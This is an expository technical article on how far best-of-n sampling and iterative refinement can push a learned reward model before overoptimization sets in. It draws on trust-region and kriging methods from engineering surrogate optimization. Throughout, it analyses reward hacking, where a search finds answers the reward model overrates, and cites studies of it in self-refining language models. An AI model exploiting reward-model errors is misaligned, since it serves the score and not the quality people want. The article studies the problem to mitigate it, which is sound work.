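# How far best-of-n sampling and iterative refinement can be pushed against a learned reward model

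## Reward models, best-of-n and the problem of overoptimization

A language model samples each token (a word or a fragment of one) from a probability distribution, so it tends to give different answers when asked the same question twice, and one is usually better than the other. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. A reward model is a network trained, usually on human preferences, to score the quality of an answer. A large part of the method's appeal is that it uses only the language model's text output and doesn't change the model itself. Best-of-n is also a common baseline for newer methods. *ATLAS* (2026), a study of how to allocate computation at answering time, includes a baseline that draws eight answers and returns the one that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2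 scores highest.

The method's weakness is that the reward model scores some answers too highly, and a search for high scores finds those answers along with the good ones. With enough search, the overrated answers can displace the good ones, and then true quality falls while the score keeps rising. This is overoptimization, which many papers call reward hacking. Choosing n therefore requires knowing how much search can be done with a given reward model before overoptimization begins.

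The base policy is the language model that generates candidate answers, before any selection. The proxy reward of an answer is the score the reward model gives it. The true reward is the quality people want, which only costly or trusted evaluation can measure.

### Training on pairwise comparisons

People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from the preference dataset PRISM. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The second answer was preferred.

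To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b depend only on the gap between their scores r(a) and r(b):

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

A gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. To build the network, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number.

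The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning on its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the best-known experimental study of the problem, Gao, Schulman and Hilton compare reward models only after shifting each one's scores so that the base policy averages zero.

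A more serious limitation is that the reward model is trained to be accurate on the kinds of answers that annotators compared. Best-of-n relies on its accuracy on the highest-scoring answers the search can find, which may be rare or missing in the training data. Liu and colleagues point out that the error that matters is the one on the answer the search chooses. That error can be large even when the average error is small. They mention repetitive, long-winded and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical cases of text that scores well but that people judge poorly. A good overall correlation with human ratings is not much more reassuring than a small average error. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) shows that two scoring rules with similar correlations can produce different gains in human-rated quality once selection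 starts to favour high scores.

### The search procedures

Best-of-n, the simplest procedure, draws n answers independently from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 1, this is equivalent to sampling from the base policy.

Soft best-of-n makes the last step random. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, pick answer i with probability proportional to e^(r_i/λ), where r_i is its score and λ is a temperature. Take two candidates with scores 1 and 2. At λ = 1 the better-scoring one wins 73% of the time, and at λ = 0.2 it wins more than 99% of the time. As λ goes to zero the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows, the choice becomes a blind draw among the candidates, which is the base policy again. (Readers who go on to the literature should check which way round λ runs. Khalaf,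 Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the same letter for the inverse of the temperature, so there a large λ means hard selection.)

Iterative refinement differs more from the other two, because the candidates themselves change as the search goes on. The version of Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, runs like this:

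1. Sample several answers, score each with the reward model and store answers and scores.
2. Take the best and the worst answer in the store, and have the language model write a critique of why one beat the other.
3. Have it turn the critique into instructions for improvement, and write a new batch of answers from those instructions.
4. Score the new batch, add it to the store and go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.
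5. Return the highest-scoring answer in the store.

Other loops have no separate reward model. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) uses a single language model with two prompts, one for writing essays and one for grading them and giving feedback. In both designs, the second round of answers depends on the scores from the first. The formulas below assume independent draws from the base policy, so they apply to best-of-n but not to these loops.

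### How far best-of-n moves the answers

The effect of best-of-n on the distribution of answers can be calculated exactly without knowing anything about the reward model, provided that no two answers get the same score. Each answer has a quantile u, the share of the base policy's answers that score below it, so an answer with u = 0.99 outscores 99% of them. For a single draw from the base policy, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout.

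Now draw n answers. The top scorer lies at or below quantile u only if all n of them do, and the chance of that is u multiplied by itself n times, or u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the selected answer's quantile:

density at u = n·u^(n−1)

The base density is 1, so this is also the density ratio, the factor by which selection multiplies the likelihood of an answer at quantile u. With n = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely, while an answer near the median has almost no chance of being selected. The ratio is largest at u = 1, where it equals n.

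Best-of-n sampling makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. A procedure can return an answer only if that answer appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of appearing in one draw. This argument also covers ties and soft best-of-n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this limit to show that the reward model's pairwise error on selected answers is at most n times its average error on the base policy's answers, which is a weak guarantee when n is 1,000.

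The usual single-number summary of the shift is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the selected answers. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Here the average is log n + (n−1) times the average of log u, and under the density n·u^(n−1) the average of log u is −1/n. Hence

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio | Share of base-policy answers that selection makes likelier |
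|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1,000 | 0.7% |

The divergence grows slowly with n. Each doubling adds at most about 0.7 nats, and the 60,000 samples per prompt in one experiment by Gao and colleagues give only about 10 nats. The last column is easier to interpret. At n = 1,000 the procedure favours fewer than one in a hundred of the answers the base policy would write, and the quality of the result depends on how well the reward model works on those answers.

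For years papers used the KL formula as an equality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, the base policy has two equally likely answers and the reward model prefers the second. Best-of-n returns the second answer unless all n draws produce the first. However large n gets, the probability of the second answer can at most double, from one half to one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

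The reason is that once the best available answer is among the draws, further draws can only repeat it or produce something worse, so the distribution stops changing. Beirami and colleagues derive the exact probability of returning an answer as F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that one draw from the base policy scores at or below that answer and G is the chance that it scores strictly below. When every single answer is very improbable, F and G are nearly equal, and the ratio of this probability to the answer's probability under the base policy is close to the density n·u^(n−1). When an answer has a sizeable base probability p, that ratio can never exceed 1/p. Ties between different answers have a similar effect. If a tenth of all answers share the top score and ties are broken at random, best-of-n cannot make any of them more than ten times likelier.

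Beirami and colleagues show that the gap between the formula and the true value is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. For long answers the gap is negligible. Even a model that gave each of 200 tokens a probability of 90% would produce that exact text less than once in a billion tries, and the gap at n = 1,000 would be under 0.002 nats. For one-word answers, the formula can be badly off. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the fact that the density ratio in the exact expression depends only on where an answer ranks. They can therefore estimate the ratio by scoring extra samples, even when a commercial interface does not provide the probabilities of whole answers.

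Soft best-of-n offers finer control over the same quantity. For a given KL divergence, the distribution with the highest expected proxy reward multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the proxy reward and λ is the temperature, and rescales so that the total is 1. Nobody can sample from it directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer. Verdun and colleagues prove that soft best-of-n approaches this distribution as n grows, and that the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1 and a temperature of 0.5, their bound guarantees that 16 samples are enough to get within 0.09 nats of it. At a temperature of 0.1, the same bound requires about 5,500 samples to guarantee getting within 1 nat. The distribution is optimal for the trade-off between *proxy* reward and divergence, so the result doesn't show whether the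 true reward improves.

### The winner's curse

In an auction where every bidder estimates the value of the same item, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated most, so the winner overpays. Khalaf and colleagues describe best-of-n as subject to the same winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name in decision analysis. In its example, reproduced in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each with an independent, unbiased error of standard deviation 1 and picks the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by 0.85, even though each individual estimate is unbiased.

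Best-of-n is more interesting when the answers do differ in quality. Suppose the true reward of the base policy's answers follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The proxy reward is the sum of the two, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal averages 2.51, so the best of 100 answers, as ranked by the reward model, has an expected proxy reward of √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55.

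Gao and colleagues give a rule for how much of that score is real when the error is of this kind. If the true reward and the error both have mean zero, an answer with proxy reward s has an expected true reward of s times the true reward's share of the total variance. The variances here are equal, so the expected true reward is half the proxy score, or about 1.77, and the other half is, on average, error.

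| n | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Expected true reward with an error-free scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The inflation grows with n, from 1.25 at n = 16 to 2.29 at n = 1,000, but the true reward also keeps rising. A user in this setting should therefore distrust the score but still draw as many samples as the budget allows. The errors make sampling less efficient, since the noisy reward model needs 100 samples to reach the true reward that a perfect one reaches with 16. Halving every score would remove the inflation but not change the ranking, so the same answer would still win.

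Inflation and overoptimization are therefore different, though people often confuse them. Inflation means that the selected answer is worse than its score suggests, while overoptimization means that it is worse than the answer a smaller search would have chosen. Inflation is almost unavoidable with a noisy score, but overoptimization requires more harmful errors than independent normal noise, such as a rare type of bad answer that gets the highest scores. Gao and colleagues inferred this from their experiments, in which true reward fell as proxy reward rose, which could not happen if normal noise were the only problem. Schweisthal and colleagues report the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy peaks and then drops as n grows while the average score of the chosen answers keeps rising.

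The turning point is the amount of search at which true reward peaks. Khalaf and colleagues call it the hacking threshold. The proxy reward rises both before and after this point, so finding it requires some information about true reward.

### The engineering counterpart

Engineers face a similar problem when they optimize designs. Suppose a team wants a wing with low drag, but each flow simulation takes a day. The team simulates a few dozen shapes, fits a faster approximate model, called a surrogate, to the results, and has an optimizer use it to search thousands of shapes. The surrogate corresponds to the reward model (Liu and colleagues call the learned reward a "surrogate objective"), the slow simulation or physical test to trusted evaluation, and the possible designs to the possible answers. Here too, the optimizer drifts towards designs that the surrogate overrates. The main difference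 is that engineers normally run the slow simulation or physical test on the chosen design, add the result to their data and refit the surrogate, so they tend to discover an overestimate soon after the optimizer finds it. Best-of-n usually sends its choice to the user untested, and the reward model's errors remain for the next prompt.

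## Engineering practice: trust regions

Engineers who optimize on a surrogate have to decide how far the optimizer may move before they next test a design on the true objective. In *A Rigorous Framework for Optimization of Expensive Functions by Surrogates*, Booker, Dennis and colleagues (1998) describe what was then standard practice. Engineers fit the surrogate once, let the optimizer search the whole design space for its minimum, and ran the true simulation on the result. Booker and colleagues object that this leaves the engineer with no next step when the result is poor, as it often is.

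A trust-region method replaces one long search with a series of short ones. Each search stays within a set distance, called the radius, of a design the engineers have already tested. Each ends with a true test, and the outcome determines the next radius. The method comes from nonlinear programming, where the surrogate was nearly always a quadratic formula. *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, 1998) extended it to the surrogates engineers use, such as simplified physics models.

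### The algorithm

Suppose that lower is better, as with drag. Write f for the true cost, m for the surrogate and x for the current design. One round goes like this:

1. Fit the surrogate so that its value and slope at x match those of the true cost.
2. Find the step s, no longer than the radius, that gives the lowest surrogate cost.
3. Run the true test at x + s.
4. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted one: ρ = (f(x) − f(x+s)) / (m(x) − m(x+s)).
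5. Move to x + s if the true cost fell. Otherwise stay at x.
6. Shrink the radius if ρ is below 0.10, enlarge it if ρ is above 0.75, and otherwise leave it alone.

Alexandrov and colleagues give 0.10 and 0.75 as typical thresholds. Some stricter versions accept a move at step 5 only if ρ exceeds a positive threshold. No version penalizes a ratio above 1, because it means the surrogate underestimated the improvement, and that error does not harm the optimization.

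Suppose the true function to minimize is f(x) = 20 − 8x + x⁴/4, which is lowest at x = 2. The surrogate is the tangent line to f at the current design. The search starts at x = 0 with a radius of 1, and the radius doubles after a very good prediction and halves after a bad one.

| Round | Current x | Radius | Proposed x | Predicted improvement | Actual improvement | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
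| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7.75 | 0.97 | Accept, double the radius |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 14 | −4 | −0.29 | Reject, halve the radius |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4.25 | 0.61 | Accept, keep the radius |

The line leaves out the x⁴ term. This hardly matters in round 1, but the longer step in round 2 reaches the steep part of the curve, and the true cost rises. The optimizer goes back to x = 1, tries half the distance and reaches the minimum (the numbers are chosen to make this happen quickly). Without a trust radius, minimizing the first line would have moved the design to the largest x available. If that were 5, the predicted cost would be −20 and the true cost about 136.

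### What the convergence proofs assume

The method works because the surrogate gets better as the radius shrinks, and gets better faster than the promised improvement disappears. The formal version of this condition is that the surrogate is "fully linear". As Chaudhry, Scheinberg and Sun (2026), in *Powell-Style Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization with Complexity Guarantees*, define it, a surrogate is fully linear within a radius Δ of x if, for some constants κ₁ and κ₂,

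|m − f| ≤ κ₁Δ² throughout the region, and the error in the slope at x is at most κ₂Δ.

The constants have to stay the same as Δ changes. The name "fully linear" is misleading, since the condition concerns the surrogate's accuracy, not its shape. A quadratic surrogate can be fully linear (*Random-subspace Ellipsoidal Trust-region Methods for Derivative-free Optimization*, 2026).

In the example, the line at x = 1 predicts an improvement of 7Δ, with an error of at most 4.5Δ² for any radius up to 2. Halving the radius halves the predicted improvement but cuts the error bound to a quarter. At a radius of 0.1, the ratio of actual to predicted improvement must be at least 0.93, and it is 0.98. Chaudhry and colleagues prove more generally that a fully linear surrogate always passes the ratio test once the radius is small enough, unless the true slope is already close to zero. The search therefore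 can't keep shrinking its radius forever at a design where the slope is not close to zero. Every accepted step also lowers the true cost by at least a fixed multiple of Δ². Since the cost has a lower limit, the search must eventually reach designs where the slope is nearly zero.

Conn, Scheinberg and Vicente (2006), in *Global Convergence of General Derivative-Free Trust-Region Algorithms*, proved convergence of this kind for surrogates built only from tested values, without slopes. "Global" means that the search converges from any starting design, though it may well stop at a local minimum rather than the best design overall.

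Without slopes, a straight-line surrogate in p variables needs p + 1 well-spread tested designs. A step can then fail because the radius is too large or because the tested designs are badly placed. Chaudhry and colleagues' algorithm distinguishes between these causes. If the surrogate isn't fully linear, the algorithm rejects the step but keeps the radius, and uses a true test to improve the surrogate. *Derivative-Free Multiobjective Trust Region Descent Method Using Radial Basis Function Surrogate Models* (Berkemeier and Peitz, 2021) makes such a repair procedure part of the definition of full linearity. The procedure must either certify the surrogate or produce a good one within a bounded number of steps.

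True tests matter even more than the surrogate's accuracy. Booker and colleagues prove that their method converges however inaccurate the surrogate is. The method restricts designs to a grid and tests points that the surrogate suggests. When the suggestions fail, it "polls" the current design's neighbours on the grid, two for each variable, testing them until it finds an improvement. If none of them is better, it halves the grid spacing. A useless surrogate wastes time but can't lead the search to a wrong answer, because the design changes only when a true test shows an improvement. However, a single failed poll can take up to 62 simulations in their main example, a helicopter rotor blade with 31 variables.

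### Savings in one engineering case

*First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization* (Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues, 2000) describes a NASA test of the method on a wing section with a flap. The team minimized drag by adjusting the angle of the wing section and the vertical position of the flap. The slower simulation included air friction and took about 21 minutes for each drag value, plus 21 to 42 minutes for the slopes. The surrogate simulation left out friction and took 23 seconds.

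| Method | Expensive drag evaluations | Expensive slope evaluations | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard optimizer, expensive simulation only | 14 | 13 | about 12 hours |
| Trust region with the cheap simulation | 3 | 3 | about 2.4 hours |

The trust-region method found the high-fidelity simulation's optimum, with about 13% less drag than the starting design, using a fifth of the computation. The surrogate was surprisingly bad. Its trends ran opposite to the simulation's, so an optimizer using it alone would have moved the design in the wrong direction. At each new design, the team multiplied the surrogate by a correction factor that made its value and slope match the simulation's. The first correction reversed the surrogate's trend.

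This is a single problem with two variables, chosen partly because the authors could plot it. Their earlier tests, which used coarser and finer versions of the same frictionless simulation, saved a factor of about three. Still, the benefit in this case came from correcting a misleading surrogate with true values and slopes, which made it usable. Human raters can supply values for a few answers but not slopes.

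Savings also depend on how many true tests it takes to build the surrogate. Gao and Li (2015), in *A derivative-free trust-region algorithm for reliability-based optimization*, minimized the cost of a beam subject to a limit on its probability of failure, which they could only estimate by random simulation. They considered full linearity too hard to impose in that setting, so their program instead leaves out each of 20 sampled designs in turn, predicts it from the others, and shrinks the region until the largest error is below a tolerance. In one setting, their method needed 49 full reliability evaluations, against 142 for a conventional gradient method. Most of that saving came from reusing simulation samples across neighbouring designs, and the same trust-region method needed 620 evaluations without this reuse.

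### When the true test is noisy

The discussion so far has assumed that the true test gives the same result every time. Many tests don't, and human judgments of text certainly don't. This noise makes the ratio random and is most harmful when the radius is small.

Suppose each test in the worked example has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The actual improvement is the difference between two tests, so its error has a standard deviation of about 0.7. At x = 1 with a radius of 1, the predicted improvement is 7 and the ratio is typically off by 0.1. With a radius of 0.1, the predicted improvement is only 0.7 and the ratio is typically off by 1. A step with a true ratio of 0.98 would then fall below the 0.10 threshold about one time in five. The algorithm would shrink the radius again, making the next ratio even noisier. To regain the precision of the larger radius, the engineer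 would have to test each design 100 times and average the results.

Chaudhry and colleagues prove a related limit for errors of bounded size. Their guarantee holds only while the trust-region radius stays above a minimum proportional to the square root of the largest error. The smallest slope the search is guaranteed to reach is also proportional to that square root, so cutting the largest error to a quarter only halves the slope.

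Binois and Larson (2025), in *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions*, present an algorithm that adjusts how often each test is repeated. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, a model that gives a variance along with each prediction. By default, each new design gets enough repeats to reduce the variance there by at least 20%. A new design can't become the centre of the region while its variance is more than four times that of the current centre. This guards against the winner's curse, since the new design's good result may be luck. The radius shrinks only if the variation in the predicted objective across the region is at least ten times the average variance of the predictions. Otherwise a failed step more likely reflects noise than an excessive radius.

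The paper tests the method on tuning a quantum circuit, where setting up a circuit costs about 100 to 1,000 times as much as taking one measurement. A version that took the set-up cost into account reached the target accuracy at about 46% lower cost than the default version. It took more measurements (about 13,100 against 10,800) but on fewer designs (56 against 119). The comparison is between two versions of the paper's own method over five repetitions, and the paper gives no convergence proof for the modified algorithm. The shrinking rule seems the most useful part for other settings, since a ratio test on noisy ratings would have the same problem.

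### A KL limit compared with a radius

In best-of-n, the closest equivalent to a trust-region radius is a limit on KL divergence, or simply on n. The radius and the limit both restrict how far the search can go using an imperfect score, but they are less alike than they seem.

Engineers used fixed limits, called move limits, which they set by intuition and did not adjust with a test. Alexandrov and colleagues accept that move limits can work but know of no convergence proof for an algorithm that uses them. A team that picks n = 16 and keeps it is using a move limit. A trust region would compare the true gain with the predicted gain and change n accordingly. This requires trusted ratings of the selected answers (the section on audits considers such a test).

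Even with a ratio test, reducing n does not necessarily make the reward model more accurate. *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods* (2025) describes two roles for the radius, setting the length of the step and controlling the accuracy of the surrogate's slope. A KL limit has only the first role. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, the true gain is half the predicted gain however small the search, so the trust-region proof that a small enough step always passes has no equivalent here. The engineering thresholds would also work poorly in this example, because a ratio of 0.5 would leave the radius unchanged even though true reward keeps rising with n.

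Too much caution also does more harm in best-of-n. An engineer who shrinks the trust region mostly loses time, because later steps continue from the improved design. Best-of-n takes a single step from the base policy, so no later step can recover the quality lost by setting n too low.

The most basic difference is that a radius measures how far a design is from one that someone has tested, while KL divergence compares two whole distributions, which may contain no answers close to a tested one. An engineer at a radius of zero has the tested design itself, but a user at a KL divergence of zero gets an ordinary draw from the base policy, which may be unlike anything that annotators compared.

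A small KL divergence can also allow large changes in the probability of individual answers. Suppose a policy returns one particular bad answer 1% of the time, where the base policy would return it once in a million, and leaves the relative odds of all other answers unchanged. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2. Best-of-n can't do this because it makes no answer more than n times as likely, a cap that gives stronger protection than a KL limit alone. But the cap doesn't limit how wrong the reward model can be about any one bad answer.

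The proofs would still not apply if a search stayed near tested answers in some other sense, such as by changing only a few words. They assume that the true objective changes smoothly with the design, but adding "not" to a sentence can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

The choice of distance matters in engineering too. In the rotor-blade problem of Booker and colleagues, the variables differed in size by ten orders of magnitude. A trust-region program run without rescaling the variables found the lowest vibration of any method. Its radius held the large-valued variables almost fixed and barely restricted the small-valued ones, which by luck later turned out to be the ones that mattered. KL divergence also has a built-in scaling, set by the base policy's probabilities, and it is not guaranteed to restrict the search where the reward model is least reliable.

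## Engineering practice: infill criteria and estimates of model error

A trust region treats all designs equally if they are the same distance from the current one, even though the surrogate may be much less accurate at some of them. Other methods estimate the surrogate's error at each design and use that estimate in their infill criterion, the rule for choosing which design to test next. A high estimated error counts in a design's favour under such a criterion. Error estimates are useful for best-of-n too, but there a high estimate should usually count against a candidate.

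### Kriging's prediction and its standard error

The usual surrogate for this purpose is the Gaussian process, which engineers call kriging. The name comes from geology, where researchers in the early 1960s used the method to estimate mineral concentrations from scattered core samples. Kriging assumes that similar designs perform similarly. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, make the correlation between the values at two designs fall with the distance between them:

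correlation = exp(−Σ θ_h · |difference in variable h|^p_h)

A large θ_h means performance changes quickly with variable h, and p_h controls how smooth the change is. The fitting program sets these parameters, along with an overall mean μ and variance σ², to make the tested values as probable as possible.

The formulas are simplest with a single tested design. If its value is y, and a new design has correlation r with it, then (treating μ as known)

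prediction = μ + r(y − μ)

standard error = σ√(1 − r²)

Suppose higher is better, μ is 100, σ is 10, and the tested design scored 120. A close neighbour with r = 0.9 has a predicted score of 118 and a standard error of 4.4. At r = 0.5, the prediction is 110 and the standard error is 8.7. A design too different to be correlated with the tested one gets the overall mean, 100, with a standard error of 10. With several tested designs, the calculation uses all their correlations at once, but predictions and standard errors follow the same pattern. The standard error is zero at every tested design because the simulation would give the same result again. Dubourg, Sudret and Bourinet (2011), in *Reliability-based design optimization using kriging surrogates and subset simulation*, emphasize that the standard error reflects only a lack of knowledge, not randomness in the design's performance.

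The standard error is itself an estimate. It depends only on where the tested designs lie and on parameters fitted to their results. The formula treats those parameters as exact, so Jones and his co-authors expect the standard error to be slightly too small when there are few tests. *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces* (Jones, 2001) gives an example where it fails completely. The true function is a sine wave, and all the tests happen to fall on its crests. Every result is 1, so the fitted mean is 1 and the fitted variance is zero. The surrogate therefore predicts 1 everywhere, with a standard error of zero.

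### Cross-validation and ensembles

Jones and colleagues check the standard errors before using them. Like Gao and Li, they use cross-validation, which predicts each tested design from the others, but they also divide each prediction error by its standard error. If the surrogate is sound, almost all these ratios should lie between −3 and 3. On Goldstein–Price, a standard test function, 21 tests gave one ratio of about 4, and the other ratios tended to fall as the predicted value rose. Refitting the surrogate to the logarithms of the values brought every ratio within the limits. The predictions were still not very accurate, but the standard errors now reflected their inaccuracy fairly well, which an infill criterion needs.

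Cross-validation can detect errors only at tested designs. In the sine-wave example, it would show no error, because the remaining crests predict the omitted one perfectly. A reward model that does well on held-out human comparisons could have the same problem, since the search may find answers unlike any in those comparisons.

An ensemble is another way to estimate error. The engineer fits several surrogates to different parts of the data and takes their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Black-Box Optimization with Ensemble Surrogate Modeling*, combine surrogates in two ways, one meant to give steadier predictions early in the search and the other to give more accurate predictions later. They build both ensembles from neural networks, because Gaussian processes become expensive and often unreliable when a design has many variables. In the steadier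 ensemble, each surrogate trains on a random half of the tested designs. The program then ranks the surrogates by accuracy, splits the ranking into groups and picks one at random from each group, so that the final ensemble stays varied. But surrogates with the same architecture and overlapping data can all make the same mistake, and then their agreement is misleading. (The section on penalizing uncertain rewards covers ensembles of reward models.)

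### Why testing the best prediction is not enough

The obvious infill criterion, which is to test the design with the best prediction, refit the surrogate and repeat, can miss the best design. Jones and colleagues show this by minimizing a function of one variable. After five tests, the surrogate is lowest at about x = 2.8, close to a local minimum of the true function. Further rounds converge on that local minimum and miss a lower one elsewhere. The criterion does not take the standard error into account, so it does not favor testing near x = 8.3, where that error is largest.

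Jones found a worse case, in which the procedure stops at a point that is not even a local minimum. This happens when the surrogate's lowest point falls on a design the engineer has already tested. Testing it again adds no information, so the surrogate stays the same and the search stops, even if the true function still slopes downhill there. An exact match is unlikely, but many programs stop once the surrogate's minimum is close enough to a tested design, so they could fail this way.

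Testing a little to either side of the point would reveal the slope. The trust-region method of Alexandrov and colleagues avoids the problem by matching the surrogate's slope to the true one, but it guarantees only that the search will converge to a point where the slope is zero. Jones cites a theorem by Törn and Žilinskas that a method is guaranteed to find the global optimum of any continuous function only if its tests eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible design. Nobody can run that many tests, but the theorem does show that a global search has to keep returning to regions it has neglected.

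### Expected improvement and confidence bounds

Infill criteria that use the standard error give the search a reason to return. The best known is expected improvement. It averages the possible gains over the best design tested so far, and counts any worse result as a gain of zero, because the engineer would simply keep the old design. Suppose again that higher is better. Write f* for the best tested value, ŷ for the prediction at a new design and s for its standard error. If the uncertainty is normal, then

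expected improvement = (ŷ − f*)·Φ(u) + s·φ(u), where u = (ŷ − f*)/s

Here Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u, and φ(u) is its density at u. The expected improvement rises with both the prediction and the standard error.

A confidence-bound criterion is simpler. It ranks designs by ŷ + κs, where the engineer chooses κ, the number of standard errors to add. Suppose the best tested value is 10 and there are two candidates for the next test:

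| Design | Prediction | Standard error | Chance of beating 10 | Expected improvement | ŷ + s | ŷ − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.2 | 0.1 | 98% | 0.20 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| B | 9.5 | 2.0 | 40% | 0.57 | 11.5 | 7.5 |

Expected improvement and the upper bound (with κ = 1) both favour testing B, although the surrogate predicts that B will be worse than the engineer's current design. B will probably be worse, but it could be much better, whereas A can improve on the current design only slightly.

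Some engineers use the probability of improvement instead. This favours A if any improvement counts, but it favours B if the target is 11, because B has a 23% chance of reaching that and A has almost none. Jones found this criterion very sensitive to the target, and suggests trying a range of targets at once. He also proves that trying every target produces the same search as trying every value of κ.

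These criteria depend on an accurate standard error. Jones tried a confidence bound on a function that looked much smoother in the first few tests than it was. He was minimizing, so he subtracted five standard errors from the prediction. Even with that wide margin, the bound in the region containing the true minimum stayed above the best value already found, and the search never went back there. Expected improvement found the minimum, but only after a nearly exhaustive search around the first good design.

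Jones's remedy is to refit the parameters for each untested design instead of fitting them to the tests alone. The method assumes that the design reaches some target value, chooses the parameters that make this as plausible as possible, and measures how plausible it is. This is more robust and can handle even the sine wave, but in Jones's example it took 15 tests to find the right region, while probability of improvement with many targets took 10.

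### Deciding when to stop

Engineers can also use expected improvement to decide when to stop testing. The algorithm of Jones and colleagues starts with about ten tests per variable, then repeatedly tests the design with the highest expected improvement. It stops when that figure falls below 1% of the best value found.

On two standard functions of two variables, the algorithm stopped after 28 and 32 tests, within 0.2% of the true minimum. With three variables it stopped after 34 tests with an error of 1.7%. With six variables it stopped after 84 tests with an error of 1.9%, and would have needed 121 tests to get within 1%. The paper gives two reasons for stopping too early. The standard error tends to be too small, and the formula counts only the gain from the next test, although several more tests might improve the result much more. Requiring the criterion to hold twice in a row reduced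 the errors to 0.5% and 0.6%.

Ghassemi, Lulekar and Chowdhury (2019), in *Adaptive Model Refinement with Batch Bayesian Sampling*, use a rule that works with any surrogate whose error distribution the engineer can estimate. Their program uses the surrogate until the estimated errors are larger than the improvements the search is currently making, then runs new simulations and refits the surrogate.

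The same comparison would be easy to make in best-of-n, but it should trigger a test rather than an automatic stop. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, raising n from 100 to 1,000 adds about 1.0 to the expected proxy reward. That gain is no more than the standard deviation of the reward model's error, yet true reward still rises by about 0.5.

### When uncertainty should count against a candidate

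The engineer in the example above has good reason to prefer design B, but only because a true test comes next and B can be rejected if it does badly. In that case the engineer has used one simulation, but still has the old design with its value of 10 and can use the result to improve the surrogate. The expected value of the better of the old design and the tested one is 10.57 after testing B and 10.20 after testing A. If the engineer had to build one of the new designs without testing it, A would be the better choice, with an expected value of 10.2 compared with 9.5 for B.

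This removes the bonus for uncertainty but doesn't yet justify a penalty. One reason for a penalty is that a search over many candidates tends to select overestimates, and the largest overestimates occur where the reward model is least accurate. Suppose 100 answers have the same true reward, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for half of them and 2 for the other half. The top-scoring answer will almost certainly come from the second half, and its score will be about 4.5 too high on average. A user might also want a penalty because a very bad answer does more harm than a very good one does good.

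The answer chosen by best-of-n is normally final, so a pessimistic score such as ŷ − κs makes more sense than an optimistic one. The same applies to iterative refinement when the only check between rounds is another score from the same reward model, because rescoring doesn't reveal that model's errors. (The next section covers experiments by engineers who also had to optimize without new tests.) A developer who collects human ratings to retrain the reward model can use the same uncertainty estimates both to pick promising but uncertain answers for the raters and to pick answers with a high pessimistic score for users.

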